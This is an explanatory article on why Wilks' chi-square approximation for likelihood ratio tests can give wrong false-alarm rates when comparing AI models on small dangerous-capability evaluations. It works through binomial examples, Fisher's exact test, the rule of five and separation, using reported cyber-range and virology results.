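# When Wilks' chi-square approximation fails for comparing AI models on small safety evaluations

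## Likelihood ratio tests and small safety evaluations

The likelihood ratio test is a standard way to choose between two explanations of the same data when one is a special case of the other. An evaluator can use it to test whether two AI models have the same success rate on a dangerous task or each have their own. By convention, the evaluator concludes that the models differ if the resulting statistic exceeds 3.84. This threshold comes from a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938, which describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are often far from that limit. Many have only a few dozen items, some have a single task that a model attempts ten or twelve times, and scores are often close to zero or perfect.

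### What a safety evaluation consists of

A safety evaluation is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators use to estimate what an AI model can do, or is inclined to do, in areas that matter for public safety, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone obtain a pathogen. Language models produce partly random output, so evaluators often have the model attempt an item several times, with each attempt called a run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the resulting data as nested, with runs inside items, items inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. Evaluators usually give the same items to several AI models.

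The simplest score is pass or fail. If every run has the same chance of success and no run affects another, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Other evaluations produce graded scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both kinds. Mythos 5.1 earned end-to-end scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies, it met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten.

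Evaluators mostly ask three questions about such data. The first is whether model A differs from model B. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the security company's 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Few people would need a test to believe that gap is real. Anthropic's scores on a multiple-choice virology exam are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on an updated version of the exam, but on the old version Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful.

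A score of zero does not establish that a capability is absent. Neither of OpenAI's models solved any of the challenges in Irregular's top difficulty tier, which could mean that they lack the ability or that they have it but succeed too rarely for it to show. An observed score alone also cannot settle whether the underlying rate is below a threshold, because the score is uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who has decided to worry at 25% correct answers, and ask whether 24.9% is then harmless and 25.1% risky. Anthropic's score of 0.81 on the long virology tasks presents the same difficulty, since Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score above which it would call performance notable.

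### Why the sets are small

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) says test sets are shrinking because expert labels are expensive. As evaluators move from school-level questions to specialised work, test sets shrink from thousands of examples to tens or hundreds. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost around $2 million. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The paper also lists sets of 500 programming problems, 75 machine-learning competitions and 15 competition mathematics problems, and takes one of its illustrations from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. These sets measure general ability rather than danger, but the same costs limit the size of safety evaluations. Irregular's suite of 226 challenges is large for the field, and its two other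 suites have 22 tasks and 10 scenarios.

The smallest evaluations have one item. AISI, for example, builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole chain of attack steps by itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that work on the hardest range, Zero Energy, lasted five months, including the time needed to harden it. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on it succeeded, as did the 11 that GPT-6 Astra finished. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Leaving out unfinished runs, each model's observed success rate is therefore 0% or 100%.

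The scarcest resource here is probably the range itself. A hundred more runs would show precisely how often a model breaks into this network, but not how it would fare on another. Money for more runs does not look like the main obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, which puts a dozen at roughly $2,000. Time is tighter, because the median solve took 15.4 hours (42.6 for GPT-6 Astra) and AISI tested the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. Runs can be more expensive on other benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues mention some on which a single task can use hundreds of dollars of model output, and they designed their method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

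Evaluators can draw large conclusions from very little data. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models for their developers and the public, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement primarily on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget, together with a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic.

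### From counts to a test statistic

Suppose a model passes 7 out of 10 runs, and an evaluator wonders whether its true success rate could be 50%. The likelihood of a rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate were the true one. For a rate θ, it is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, apart from a constant that cancels when rates are compared. This is about 0.00098 at θ = 0.5 and 0.00222 at θ = 0.7. The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.7, so 0.7 is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of the unknown parameter that makes the data most probable. For pass/fail data, this estimate is the observed proportion of passes.

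The restriction under test, here "the rate is 50%", is the null hypothesis. The likelihood ratio statistic, T, measures how much worse the data fit once that restriction is in force:

T = 2 × (maximised log-likelihood of the full model − maximised log-likelihood under the null hypothesis)

The full model is the statistical model whose parameters can take any value. In the example, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 2.28, its natural logarithm is 0.82, and T is 1.65. T is never negative, because restricting the parameters cannot improve the best fit. It is zero when the best unrestricted fit satisfies the null hypothesis.

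To judge whether 1.65 is large, the evaluator calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a T at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. This requires a reference distribution, the distribution of T under the null hypothesis. Wilks' theorem states that, for large samples and under conditions on the parameters and the data, this distribution is approximately chi-square, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of restrictions the null hypothesis imposes.

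The sum of the squares of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, 5% of the distribution lies above 3.84, which is the square of 1.96, the cut-off that leaves 2.5% in each tail of the standard normal. With two degrees of freedom, 5% lies above 5.99. An evaluator would need this cut-off to test whether three AI models share one success rate, because that hypothesis reduces the number of free rates from three to one.

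Most null hypotheses leave some parameter unspecified. For example, the hypothesis that two models have the same success rate doesn't specify that rate, so the evaluator has to estimate it. Statisticians call such a quantity a nuisance parameter. Wilks' theorem is appealing largely because, in the large-sample limit, the distribution of T doesn't depend on the nuisance parameter's value, so the same critical value applies whether the common rate is 30% or 60%. In a finite sample, the distribution depends at least slightly on that rate.

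### A case where the approximation works

Take two models and a large pool of items. Each model gets its own random 300, so that the two counts are independent. Model A passes 180 (60%) and model B passes 150 (50%). Under the null hypothesis they share one rate, and the best estimate of it is 330 passes out of 600, or 55%. The log-likelihoods are:

- full model: 180 ln 0.60 + 120 ln 0.40 + 150 ln 0.50 + 150 ln 0.50 = −409.848
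- null hypothesis: 330 ln 0.55 + 270 ln 0.45 = −412.883

The difference is 3.035, so T = 6.07. The null hypothesis has one fewer free rate, so the chi-square distribution has one degree of freedom and gives a p-value of 0.014. T exceeds 3.84, the critical value at the 5% level, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the models differ.

Two checks show that the approximation is sound here. First, without using likelihood, an evaluator can divide the difference in pass rates (0.10) by its standard error under the null hypothesis (0.0406) and square the result, which gives 6.06, nearly the same as T. Second, and more directly, the binomial distribution shows that T exceeds 3.84 about 5.4% of the time when both models have a true pass rate of 55% and are tested on 300 items each. This differs slightly from the 5% that the approximation predicts because passes come in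 whole numbers, but the difference is unlikely to change anyone's decision about an AI model.

### False alarms and missed capabilities

A test's nominal level is the error rate the evaluator aims for, here 5%. Its size is the rate at which it actually rejects a true null hypothesis, 5.4% in the example. In a safety evaluation, such an error is usually a false alarm, in which the evaluator reports that a new model is more dangerous than the old one, or has acquired a capability, when the data are only noise. A developer may then hold back a harmless product or add safeguards that hinder legitimate users, and a few false alarms make the next warning easier to ignore.

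The opposite error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means missing a capability. A test's power is the probability that it avoids this error, and it depends on the size of the real effect and the amount of data. If the true rates in the example are 60% and 50%, a test with 300 items per model detects the difference about 69% of the time. With 30 items per model, that falls to about one time in eight. Small samples also make it hard to show that a capability is absent. A model that can break into a network on one attempt in ten will fail twelve attempts in a row 28% of the time, giving it the same record as a model that cannot do it at all.

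The nominal level limits how often a test reports a difference that doesn't exist, but not how often it misses a real one. That suits a drug trial, where the burden of proof is on whoever claims the drug works, but is less suitable for safety testing, because people can easily mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of safety. If there is a safety threshold, such as 25%, an evaluator can reverse the burden by making "the rate is at least 25%" the null hypothesis and calling the model safe only if the data reject it. The dangerous mistake is then a false rejection, which clears an unsafe model. A test whose size is double its nominal level clears twice as many borderline models as the evaluator intended.

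If the reference distribution is wrong, the test can err in either direction. When T exceeds 3.84 too often under the null hypothesis, the p-values overstate the evidence. When T almost never exceeds it, the test loses power, which is already limited in a small evaluation. An evaluator therefore has to check whether 3.84 is the right threshold for the data before interpreting T.

If the model with ten runs had passed 8 of them, T against a rate of 50% would have been 3.85, just above the 5% threshold, and by symmetry 2 passes give the same value. A model whose true rate is 50% gets 8 or more passes, or 2 or fewer, 10.9% of the time, so the nominal 5% test has a size of 10.9%. Raising the threshold to 3.9 excludes 2 and 8 passes and reduces the size to 2.1%. No threshold in between gives 5%, because ten runs have only eleven possible results. Bowyer and colleagues found a related problem in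 larger samples, where nominal 95% intervals from a similar large-sample argument contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. The ten-run test is an easy case, because the runs are independent, the null rate is midway between 0 and 1, and there is no nuisance parameter to estimate.

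## Wilks' theorem and the conditions its proof uses

Wilks (1938) presented the result behind the 3.84 threshold in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses*. If the full model has d free parameters and the null hypothesis leaves k of them free, the chi-square distribution has d − k degrees of freedom. The result holds in the limit as the number of observations n grows, under certain regularity conditions.

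Textbooks list the regularity conditions in different ways. MIT's *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015), a set of lecture notes, reports a suggestion by the statistician Aad van der Vaart that Wilks' original proof was not rigorous. Later proofs are more rigorous. Each condition supports a particular step, and a small evaluation can undermine some steps while leaving others intact, so it helps to follow one of these proofs step by step.

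### One parameter, step by step

The derivation here follows Brazzale and Mameli (2023), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, with pass/fail data as the example. A model attempts n independent items and passes x of them, and the null hypothesis fixes its success rate at θ₀. The log-likelihood is x ln θ + (n − x) ln(1 − θ), and its slope, which statisticians call the score, is

x/θ − (n − x)/(1 − θ)

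**The score is zero at the estimate.** The log-likelihood has zero slope at its maximum, θ̂ = x/n, provided the maximum lies strictly inside the range of allowed values. If a model fails all ten items, the maximum is at θ = 0, where the slope is −10, and the curve would keep rising if rates could be negative. The formal condition requires the true value to be in the interior of its range. A true rate of 10% meets this condition, but a model with that rate still fails all ten items 35% of the time. With 100 items, the chance of failing all of them is 0.003%.

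**The log-likelihood is close to a parabola near the top.** A Taylor expansion around θ̂ has no linear term, because the slope there is zero, and leaves

T = j(θ̂)(θ̂ − θ₀)² + remainder

Here j(θ̂) is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum, which for pass/fail data is n/(θ̂(1 − θ̂)). The remainder is one third of (θ̂ − θ₀)³ times the third derivative of the log-likelihood at some point between θ₀ and θ̂. For the model that passed 7 runs out of 10, tested against a rate of 50%, the parabola gives 1.90 and the true T is 1.65. A model that passes 520 runs out of 1,000 is the same number of standard errors from 50%. For that model, the parabola gives 1.603 and the true T is 1.600.

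This step requires the log-likelihood to have three derivatives near the true value, with the third growing no faster than n. The estimate must also converge to the true value, or the expansion describes the wrong part of the curve. Convergence requires the parameter to be identifiable, meaning that different values of it give different distributions of the data. It also requires the number of parameters to stay fixed as data accumulate, which rules out a separate difficulty parameter for every new item. Finally, the expected curvature, called the Fisher information, must be finite, and it must be greater than zero because the expansion of a flat log-likelihood has no quadratic term.

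If these conditions hold, the error in the estimate shrinks like 1/√n while the third derivative grows like n, so the remainder shrinks like 1/√n. For pass/fail data, the leading part of the remainder is proportional to (1 − 2θ₀)/√(nθ₀(1 − θ₀)). When passes are rare, this expression is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of passes. The approximation therefore needs enough passes and enough failures, and the number of items is a poor guide to either.

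**The estimate is approximately normal.** The score at θ₀ is a sum of n contributions, one per item. If the null hypothesis is true, each contribution has mean zero, and the variance of the sum equals the Fisher information, i(θ₀) = n/(θ₀(1 − θ₀)). Sums of many independent quantities are approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so the score is too. Dividing the score by the Fisher information gives θ̂ − θ₀, exactly for pass/fail data and approximately in general. So (θ̂ − θ₀)√i(θ₀) is approximately standard normal.

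This step needs independent observations and a correct likelihood. If runs on the same item tend to succeed or fail together, the variance of the score no longer matches the curvature, and T is on the wrong scale. The step also requires that the range of possible data not depend on θ. Under that condition, the score averages zero because the total probability of all possible datasets stays at 1 as θ changes.

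T is now the ratio j(θ̂)/i(θ₀) times the square of an approximately standard normal variable. The ratio tends to 1, so T is approximately chi-square with one degree of freedom.

Brazzale and Mameli give an example in which only the range condition fails. Each observation is an unknown minimum θ plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1, which could describe solving times with a fixed start-up delay. The likelihood rises with θ until θ passes the smallest observation, then drops to zero, so it is not flat at its maximum. T equals 2n times the gap between the smallest observation and θ₀, and its distribution is exactly chi-square with two degrees of freedom, although the hypothesis restricts only one parameter. An evaluator who used the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84 would reject a true null hypothesis 14.7% of the time.

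### Adding nuisance parameters

When two models share an unknown rate, the proof has to show that the test statistic still has a chi-square limit when that rate is estimated. MIT's earlier lecture notes, *A likelihood ratio test for nested composite hypotheses* (2003), prove the general case using what is essentially Pythagoras' theorem.

Rotating and rescaling the parameters makes the Fisher information the same in every direction. Near the true value, the log-likelihood is then approximately quadratic and falls equally in every direction from its maximum. The estimate's d coordinates, measured from the true value, are approximately independent standard normal variables. Maximising over the full model raises the log-likelihood above its value at the truth by half the squared distance from the truth to the estimate. The null hypothesis is a flat k-dimensional surface through the truth, and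 maximising over it raises the log-likelihood by only half the squared length of the estimate's projection onto the surface. Twice the difference between the two maxima is the squared length of the component perpendicular to the surface, which is a sum of d − k squared normals. This sum does not depend on where the projection falls on the surface, so its approximate distribution does not depend on the nuisance parameter.

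In the comparison of 180 and 150 passes out of 300, the surface is the line where the two rates are equal. The squared perpendicular distance to that line is 6.06, the same as in the standard-error calculation.

The geometric argument requires nested hypotheses, meaning that the null hypothesis is a special case of the full model. If one hypothesis sets the rate at 10% and the other sets it at 30%, the null hypothesis is not a surface inside a larger space, and T can be negative. The surface must also look flat and unbounded from close up, which it does not at an edge. The full model must also actually have d dimensions. Suppose an evaluator uses one parameter for an AI model's skill and another for a benchmark's easiness, but the success rate depends only on their sum. The Fisher information is then zero in one direction, and the statistical model has one dimension instead of the two the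 evaluator counted, so the degrees of freedom are wrong.

T is exactly chi-square for every sample size n when the data are normal with known variance and the hypothesis concerns their means, because the log-likelihood is then exactly a parabola and the estimate is exactly normal. In all other cases, the approximation error comes entirely from departures from these two properties.

### Five conditions for practical use

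In *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods*, Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues (2019) reduced the formal requirements to five for particle physicists, who also look for rare events and may see only a handful. The examples in the last column are from AI evaluation.

| Condition | What it requires | An evaluation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | Enough data | Twelve runs on one cyber range |
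| Interior | True values well away from the limits of their range | A test of whether tasks differ in difficulty at all, where the null hypothesis puts a variance at zero |
| Identifiable | Different parameter values give different predictions | A test for a hidden skill that helps on an unknown share of items, since that share means nothing if the skill does not exist |
| Nested | The null hypothesis is a special or limiting case of the full model | A contest between two unrelated curves for how success falls with task length |
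| Correct | The true process is among those the model allows | An analysis of repeated runs on one item as if they were independent items |

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The example with the unknown minimum meets all five and still has the wrong degrees of freedom. That problem can arise with times, costs and other measured quantities, but not with pass/fail scores, because a pass and a failure are both possible at every rate strictly between 0 and 1.

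Algeri and colleagues also simulated what happens when only the first condition is in doubt. In their simulation, a detector records events from a known background and possibly from a new particle. They varied the number of particle events expected under the null hypothesis and compared the true p-values with those from the chi-square distribution. With little background and a moderate signal, the true p-values oscillated around the chi-square ones because events come in whole numbers. The approximation became accurate only when the expected background and signal were both large.

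Passes do too. The table gives the size of a nominal 5% test of a single success rate, from the binomial distribution.

| Success rate under the null hypothesis | Size with 10 runs | Size with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

With ten runs, the size changes abruptly from row to row. A model that fails all ten gives T = 2.11 against a rate of 10% and T = 4.46 against 20%. That result crosses the threshold at a rate of about 17.5%, where the size jumps from about 2% to more than 16%. A rule such as "the test is conservative for small samples" would be wrong here about half the time, so the error is hard to allow for by judgement.

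### How fast the error shrinks

In regular models with continuous data, the error in the false-rejection rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the remainder in T, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The remainder makes T too large when the estimate falls on one side of θ₀ and too small when it falls on the other, and these errors mostly cancel in a two-sided test.

Normally distributed scores with an unknown variance illustrate this rate. If an evaluator tests whether their mean has a given value, T is n ln(1 + t²/(n − 1)), where t is the ordinary t statistic, so the t distribution gives the exact size of a nominal 5% test. The size is 7.0% with 10 scores and 5.4% with 40, so quadrupling the data cuts the excess over 5% to less than a quarter of what it was. For continuous scores like these, a few dozen items are nearly enough for the chi-square approximation to be accurate.

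The approximation is worse for discrete data because the test's size can change only in steps, and the height of those steps limits how closely a smooth curve can match it. The steps shrink slowly as runs are added. In the ten-run test of a 50% rate, the step at the threshold, which is the combined probability of the two results there, is 8.8 percentage points. With 1,000 runs it is 0.7 points, so a hundred times the data reduces the step by a factor of only 12, roughly the square root of the increase.

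Gaunt (2021), in *Bounds for the chi-square approximation of the power divergence family of statistics*, measures the approximation's error in two ways for counts in two or more categories. The error in averages of smooth functions of T shrinks like 1/n, even with count data. Evaluators need accurate p-values, and a p-value is the probability that T exceeds a given cut-off. Other work Gaunt cites shows that the error in this probability can shrink no faster than about n^(−3/4) with three categories.

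Gaunt's bounds go to zero only if the expected count in the rarest category grows without limit, which is consistent with the Taylor remainder. With 300 items and a true pass rate of 1%, the expected number of passes is three, and a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects the true rate 8.2% of the time. At a true rate of 50%, the same test does so 5.7% of the time. Gaunt also notes that in simulation studies with small samples, T follows the chi-square distribution less closely than the statistic from Pearson's older chi-square test, which compares observed with expected counts directly.

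An extra unknown parameter can improve the chi-square approximation. Algeri and colleagues simulated a detector that records about two events on average and whose efficiency is either known or measured with error. When the efficiency is known, T can take only a few values, so its distribution has steps and is far from chi-square. When the measurement error is large, the continuous uncertainty smooths out the steps and the approximation improves. This shows that the steps, more than the small sample itself, cause much of the approximation's error.

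### Guaranteed limits on the error

A convergence rate describes how fast the error shrinks as n grows, but not how large it is at a given n. In *Bounds for the Asymptotic Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*, Anastasiou and Reinert derived what they believe is the first explicit bound on the error in Wilks' theorem in a general setting. The bound applies to independent, identically distributed data under seven conditions, including identifiability, three derivatives and positive Fisher information. For a fixed number of parameters, it shrinks like 1/√n.

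The limit is far too loose for practical use. Anastasiou and Reinert tested it on exponentially distributed data, using the average of 1/(T² + 2) as their measure. Under the chi-square distribution, that average is 0.373. With 10,000 observations, the guaranteed maximum error was 5.934, while the error in their simulation was 0.009, about what chance alone would produce with the 100 datasets they drew. With a million observations, the guaranteed maximum was still 0.443. Since 1/(T² + 2) always lies between 0 and 0.5, its average could never have been off by more than 0.373, so neither guarantee ruled out any possible error. Anastasiou and Reinert present the result as mainly theoretical, which seems right.

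Their last example, logistic regression, is closer to AI evaluation. It models the log-odds of a pass as a weighted sum of predictors, such as which AI model made the attempt and how long the task was. Their conditions can hold for logistic regression, but the estimates generally have no closed form, so the example gives no general numerical limit.

Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, took another route and avoided the parabola altogether. For n observations and d coefficients, with n at least d, they proved that the T for testing the true values of all the coefficients stays below

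2d ln(en/d) + 2 ln(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where e is 2.718. This holds for every set of predictors and every true value of the coefficients. It even holds when the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. That happens when a model passes every run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its 12 attempts on AISI's hardest range: the estimated log-odds are infinite, but T against a rate of 50% is a perfectly ordinary 16.6.

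The formula's larger cut-off reduces the test's power. Ten runs with a single rate are a logistic regression with d = 1, and for δ = 5% the formula gives a cut-off of 12.6 instead of 3.84. Only ten passes or ten failures would then count as evidence against a rate of 50%. The cut-off is this high partly because the formula has to cover every d. Chardon and colleagues also show that with one coefficient, the cut-off needed in the worst case does not depend on n. With three or more, it grows with n, so no fixed chi-square cut-off is safe for every set of predictors.

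Their explanation of why the parabola fails matters more for evaluators than the cut-off. On the log-odds scale, an observation with success probability p contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an item that a model passes half the time and 0.0099 for one that it passes 99% of the time, so the second item contributes about 1/25 as much curvature. A benchmark on which models pass almost all or almost none of the items can therefore have many items and almost no curvature. The number of coefficients, d, also matters. When the predictors are normally distributed and none has any effect, the chi-square approximation holds only if d^(3/2) is small compared with the number of observations, n.

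### Failures that more items cure and failures that they do not

Algeri and colleagues point out that four of their conditions are properties of the statistical model, which an analyst can check by studying it, while the fifth depends on how much data the experiment collects. For an evaluation, this distinction helps determine whether paying for another hundred items would fix the test.

Adding test items will help if the problem is an asymmetric log-likelihood, an estimate that falls on the boundary of its allowed range by chance, or a coarse set of possible results. All three problems shrink as the expected numbers of passes and failures grow, so the new items need to have uncertain outcomes. Adding a hundred tasks that every model fails would raise n but barely improve the approximation.

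Adding items does not help when the structure of the problem violates the theorem's conditions. In the example with the unknown minimum, the false-rejection rate is 14.7% whether there are 50 observations or 50 million. If the null hypothesis puts a parameter on the boundary of its allowed range, T is zero about half the time, however large the sample. A parameter that has no meaning under the null hypothesis still has none with more data. If the likelihood is wrong, a larger sample can make matters worse by making a wrong answer look more precise.

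When the true value is close to a boundary but not on it, Wilks' theorem still applies with enough data. In a finite sample, the accuracy of the approximation depends on how many standard errors separate the true value from the boundary. Algeri and colleagues found that with ten expected background events and one expected signal event, T behaved roughly as if the signal were exactly zero, at least for p-values around 0.1. An evaluator with thirty tasks that differ only slightly in difficulty may have the same problem, and might not be able to collect enough tasks to avoid it.

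Simulation can often distinguish the two kinds of failure. An evaluator generates data under the null hypothesis at the actual sample size and again at ten times that size. If the false-rejection rate moves towards the nominal 5%, the original sample is too small. If it settles at another value, the chi-square distribution is the wrong reference at any sample size. This check cannot detect a wrong likelihood, because the simulated data come from the same faulty model.

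## Comparing two models on separate runs when successes are rare

In the simplest comparison of two AI models, each gets its own runs. Model A succeeds in a of its n runs and model B in b of its m runs, and the null hypothesis is that they share one success rate. (If both models attempt the same items, the results are paired and need a different test.) With observed rates p_A = a/n and p_B = b/m, and a pooled rate p = (a + b)/(n + m), the statistic is

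T = 2 × [a ln(p_A/p) + (n − a) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p)) + b ln(p_B/p) + (m − b) ln((1 − p_B)/(1 − p))]

When a model has no successes, the calculation includes a term 0 × ln 0, which counts as zero. Real Statistics' *2 x 2 Contingency Table Testing*, a guide for spreadsheet users, gets the same result by setting ln 0 to 0.

Suppose A fails all 20 runs and B succeeds in 3 of 20. The pooled rate is 7.5%, and the maximised log-likelihoods are −8.454 for the full model and −10.655 under the null hypothesis. T is therefore 4.40, and the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.036. An evaluator who relied only on this p-value would report that B has a capability that A lacks.

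Pearson's chi-square statistic, the difference in rates divided by its standard error and then squared, is 3.24 for the same data (p = 0.072). It has the same large-sample distribution as the likelihood-ratio statistic, and the two were almost equal with 300 items per model (6.07 and 6.06). Here they fall on opposite sides of the 5% cutoff of 3.84, which suggests that 20 runs per model with three successes in total is far from the large-sample limit.

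### Counting the arrangements

Ronald Fisher found a way to calculate a p-value for such data without a large-sample approximation. If the two models have the same success rate, which model made a run has no bearing on whether it succeeded. The three successes are then equally likely to be any three of the 40 runs. Of the 9,880 possible sets of three, 1,140 contain only B's runs and another 1,140 contain only A's. The probability of a result as lopsided as the observed one, which is the p-value, is therefore 2,280/9,880, or 0.23.

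This calculation does not depend on the shared success rate, θ. Every arrangement of three successes and 37 failures has the same probability, θ³(1 − θ)³⁷, so θ cancels once the evaluator takes the total of three successes as given. Fisher's exact test therefore removes this nuisance parameter at any sample size, while Wilks' theorem removes it only as the sample size goes to infinity.

Real evaluation results can also produce a gap like the one between 0.036 and 0.23. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If another model had failed all ten attempts, T for the comparison would be 4.69 (p = 0.030), but Fisher's p-value would be 0.21. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5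 in 3 of 10. For that pair, T is 1.85 (p = 0.17) and Fisher's p-value is 0.37. Neither result is significant, though Fisher's p-value is about twice the other.

### The size of the test

A p-value from Fisher's test is not proof that the chi-square one is wrong, because Fisher's test has problems of its own. The direct check, as with 300 items per model, is to add up the binomial probabilities of every pair of counts for which T exceeds 3.84. With 20 runs per model, the nominal 5% tests have these sizes:

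| Shared success rate | Expected successes per model | T above 3.84 | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 7.5% | 1.5 | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4 | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 10 | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The chi-square test almost never gives a false alarm when successes are very rare, and gives too many when they are slightly less rare. Both errors arise because T can take only a few values. If one model has no successes, T is 1.41 when the other has one, 2.88 when it has two and 4.40 when it has three. In practice, therefore, T exceeds the 3.84 threshold when one model has at least three successes and the other has none.

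At a shared success rate of 1%, a model gets three or more successes in 20 runs only about once in a thousand tries, so the test almost never rejects. At 10%, a model does so 32% of the time and has a 12% chance of scoring zero. The chance that either model gets three or more successes while the other gets none is therefore 7.9%, which accounts for nearly all of the 8.5% false rejection rate. The 5.4% false rejection rate at a success rate of 5% is close to the nominal 5% only by coincidence, because the false rejection rate has to cross 5% as it rises from near zero to 8.5%.

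More runs do not help if successes become rarer in proportion. With 200 runs per model and a shared success rate of 1%, the expected number of successes is two per model, as it was with 20 runs at 10%, and the size is 9.6%. A result of three successes against none shows why. As the number of runs grows, T for this result falls only from 4.40 to 6 ln 2, or about 4.16, so it stays above the threshold even with a million runs per model. Fisher's p-value tends to 0.25. The failures carry almost no information about which model is better, and if the models are equally good, the chance that all three successes come from the same model is close to the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

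### The rule of five

A common textbook rule is to use the chi-square approximation only if every expected count is at least five. When two models have equal numbers of runs, the expected number of successes for each is half the observed total, so the rule requires at least ten successes and ten failures across both models. It rightly rules out the approximation for comparing 0 of 20 with 3 of 20, where the expected number of successes for each model is 1.5.

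It is less reliable as a guarantee. Three designs with exactly five expected successes per model show this:

- 10 runs each at a shared rate of 50%: size 5.2%
- 20 runs each at 25%: size 5.2%
- 500 runs each at 1%: size 7.0%

The rule works well for the first two and poorly for the third, which most resembles a search for a rare dangerous behaviour. With ten expected successes per model and a very low rate, the size falls to about 5.4%, so ten is a safer minimum when successes are rare. The rule can also be too strict. With 20 runs at a rate of 20%, the expected number of successes is only four, yet the size is 5.5%.

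The rule also does not carry over from two models to one. A single model tested against a fixed rate of 50% in ten runs also has five expected successes and five expected failures, but that test had a size of 10.9%. Two models with ten runs each can produce 121 pairs of counts instead of 11 single counts, so the distribution of T has smaller steps.

### When one model always succeeds and the other never does

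Statisticians use the word separation for data in which a predictor, here the identity of the model, sorts the successes from the failures perfectly. Suppose B succeeds in all three of its runs and A in none of its three. As with a single model that passes every run, logistic regression then has no finite estimate: the best-fitting log-odds are infinite for B and minus infinity for A. (Penalised likelihood and Bayesian methods can supply one.)

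This invalidates the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error and which much regression software reports by default. If the software stops at fitted log-odds of −10 and 10, the estimated difference is 20, but its standard error is 121. The ratio is 0.17, with a p-value of 0.87. If the software continues to −20 and 20, the difference doubles to 40, but the standard error rises to about 18,000 and the p-value to above 0.99, so the larger difference looks like weaker evidence.

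A Wald test on the plain difference in success rates has the opposite problem and can understate uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a single model's confidence interval shrinks to a point when its score is 0% or 100%, because the estimated variance is zero. The interval for the difference does the same when both models have such scores. If one model succeeded in all three of its runs and the other failed in all three, the estimated difference would be exactly 100 percentage points, with no uncertainty.

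T avoids both failures because it compares likelihoods, not estimates. The full model fits separated data perfectly, with likelihood 1, while their likelihood under the null hypothesis is (1/2)⁶, so T = 12 ln 2 = 8.32. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) uses the two-sample likelihood ratio statistic to detect changes in the inputs that deployed systems receive. For data with empty categories, it recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that stays defined when a count is zero and never exceeds ln 2. With n runs per model, T is 4n times this divergence, so it can never exceed 4n ln 2, the value it takes for separated data.

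Ba adds that the chi-square calibration applies to this divergence "without modification" when categories are small. That holds in the limit, since Ba's theory assumes that every category has a probability above zero, but a finite statistic may still not follow a chi-square distribution in a small sample. If one model succeeds on all three of its runs and the other on none, the chi-square p-value is 0.004. Fisher's test gives 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to place three successes among six runs separate the models perfectly. This is the smallest p-value Fisher's test can give with three runs per model, so testing at the 5% level requires at least four runs per model.

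The AI Security Institute's results on Zero Energy are an example of separation, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The conclusion that the models differ holds under any method. Against 12 successes, even two failed attempts by Sol would give T = 11.5 and a Fisher p-value of 0.022 (doubling the smaller tail, because the numbers of runs differ). Twelve failed attempts would give T = 33.3, with a chi-square p-value of about 8 in a billion and a Fisher p-value of about 7 in ten million. The approximation would be off by a factor of about ninety, but the conclusion would be the same.

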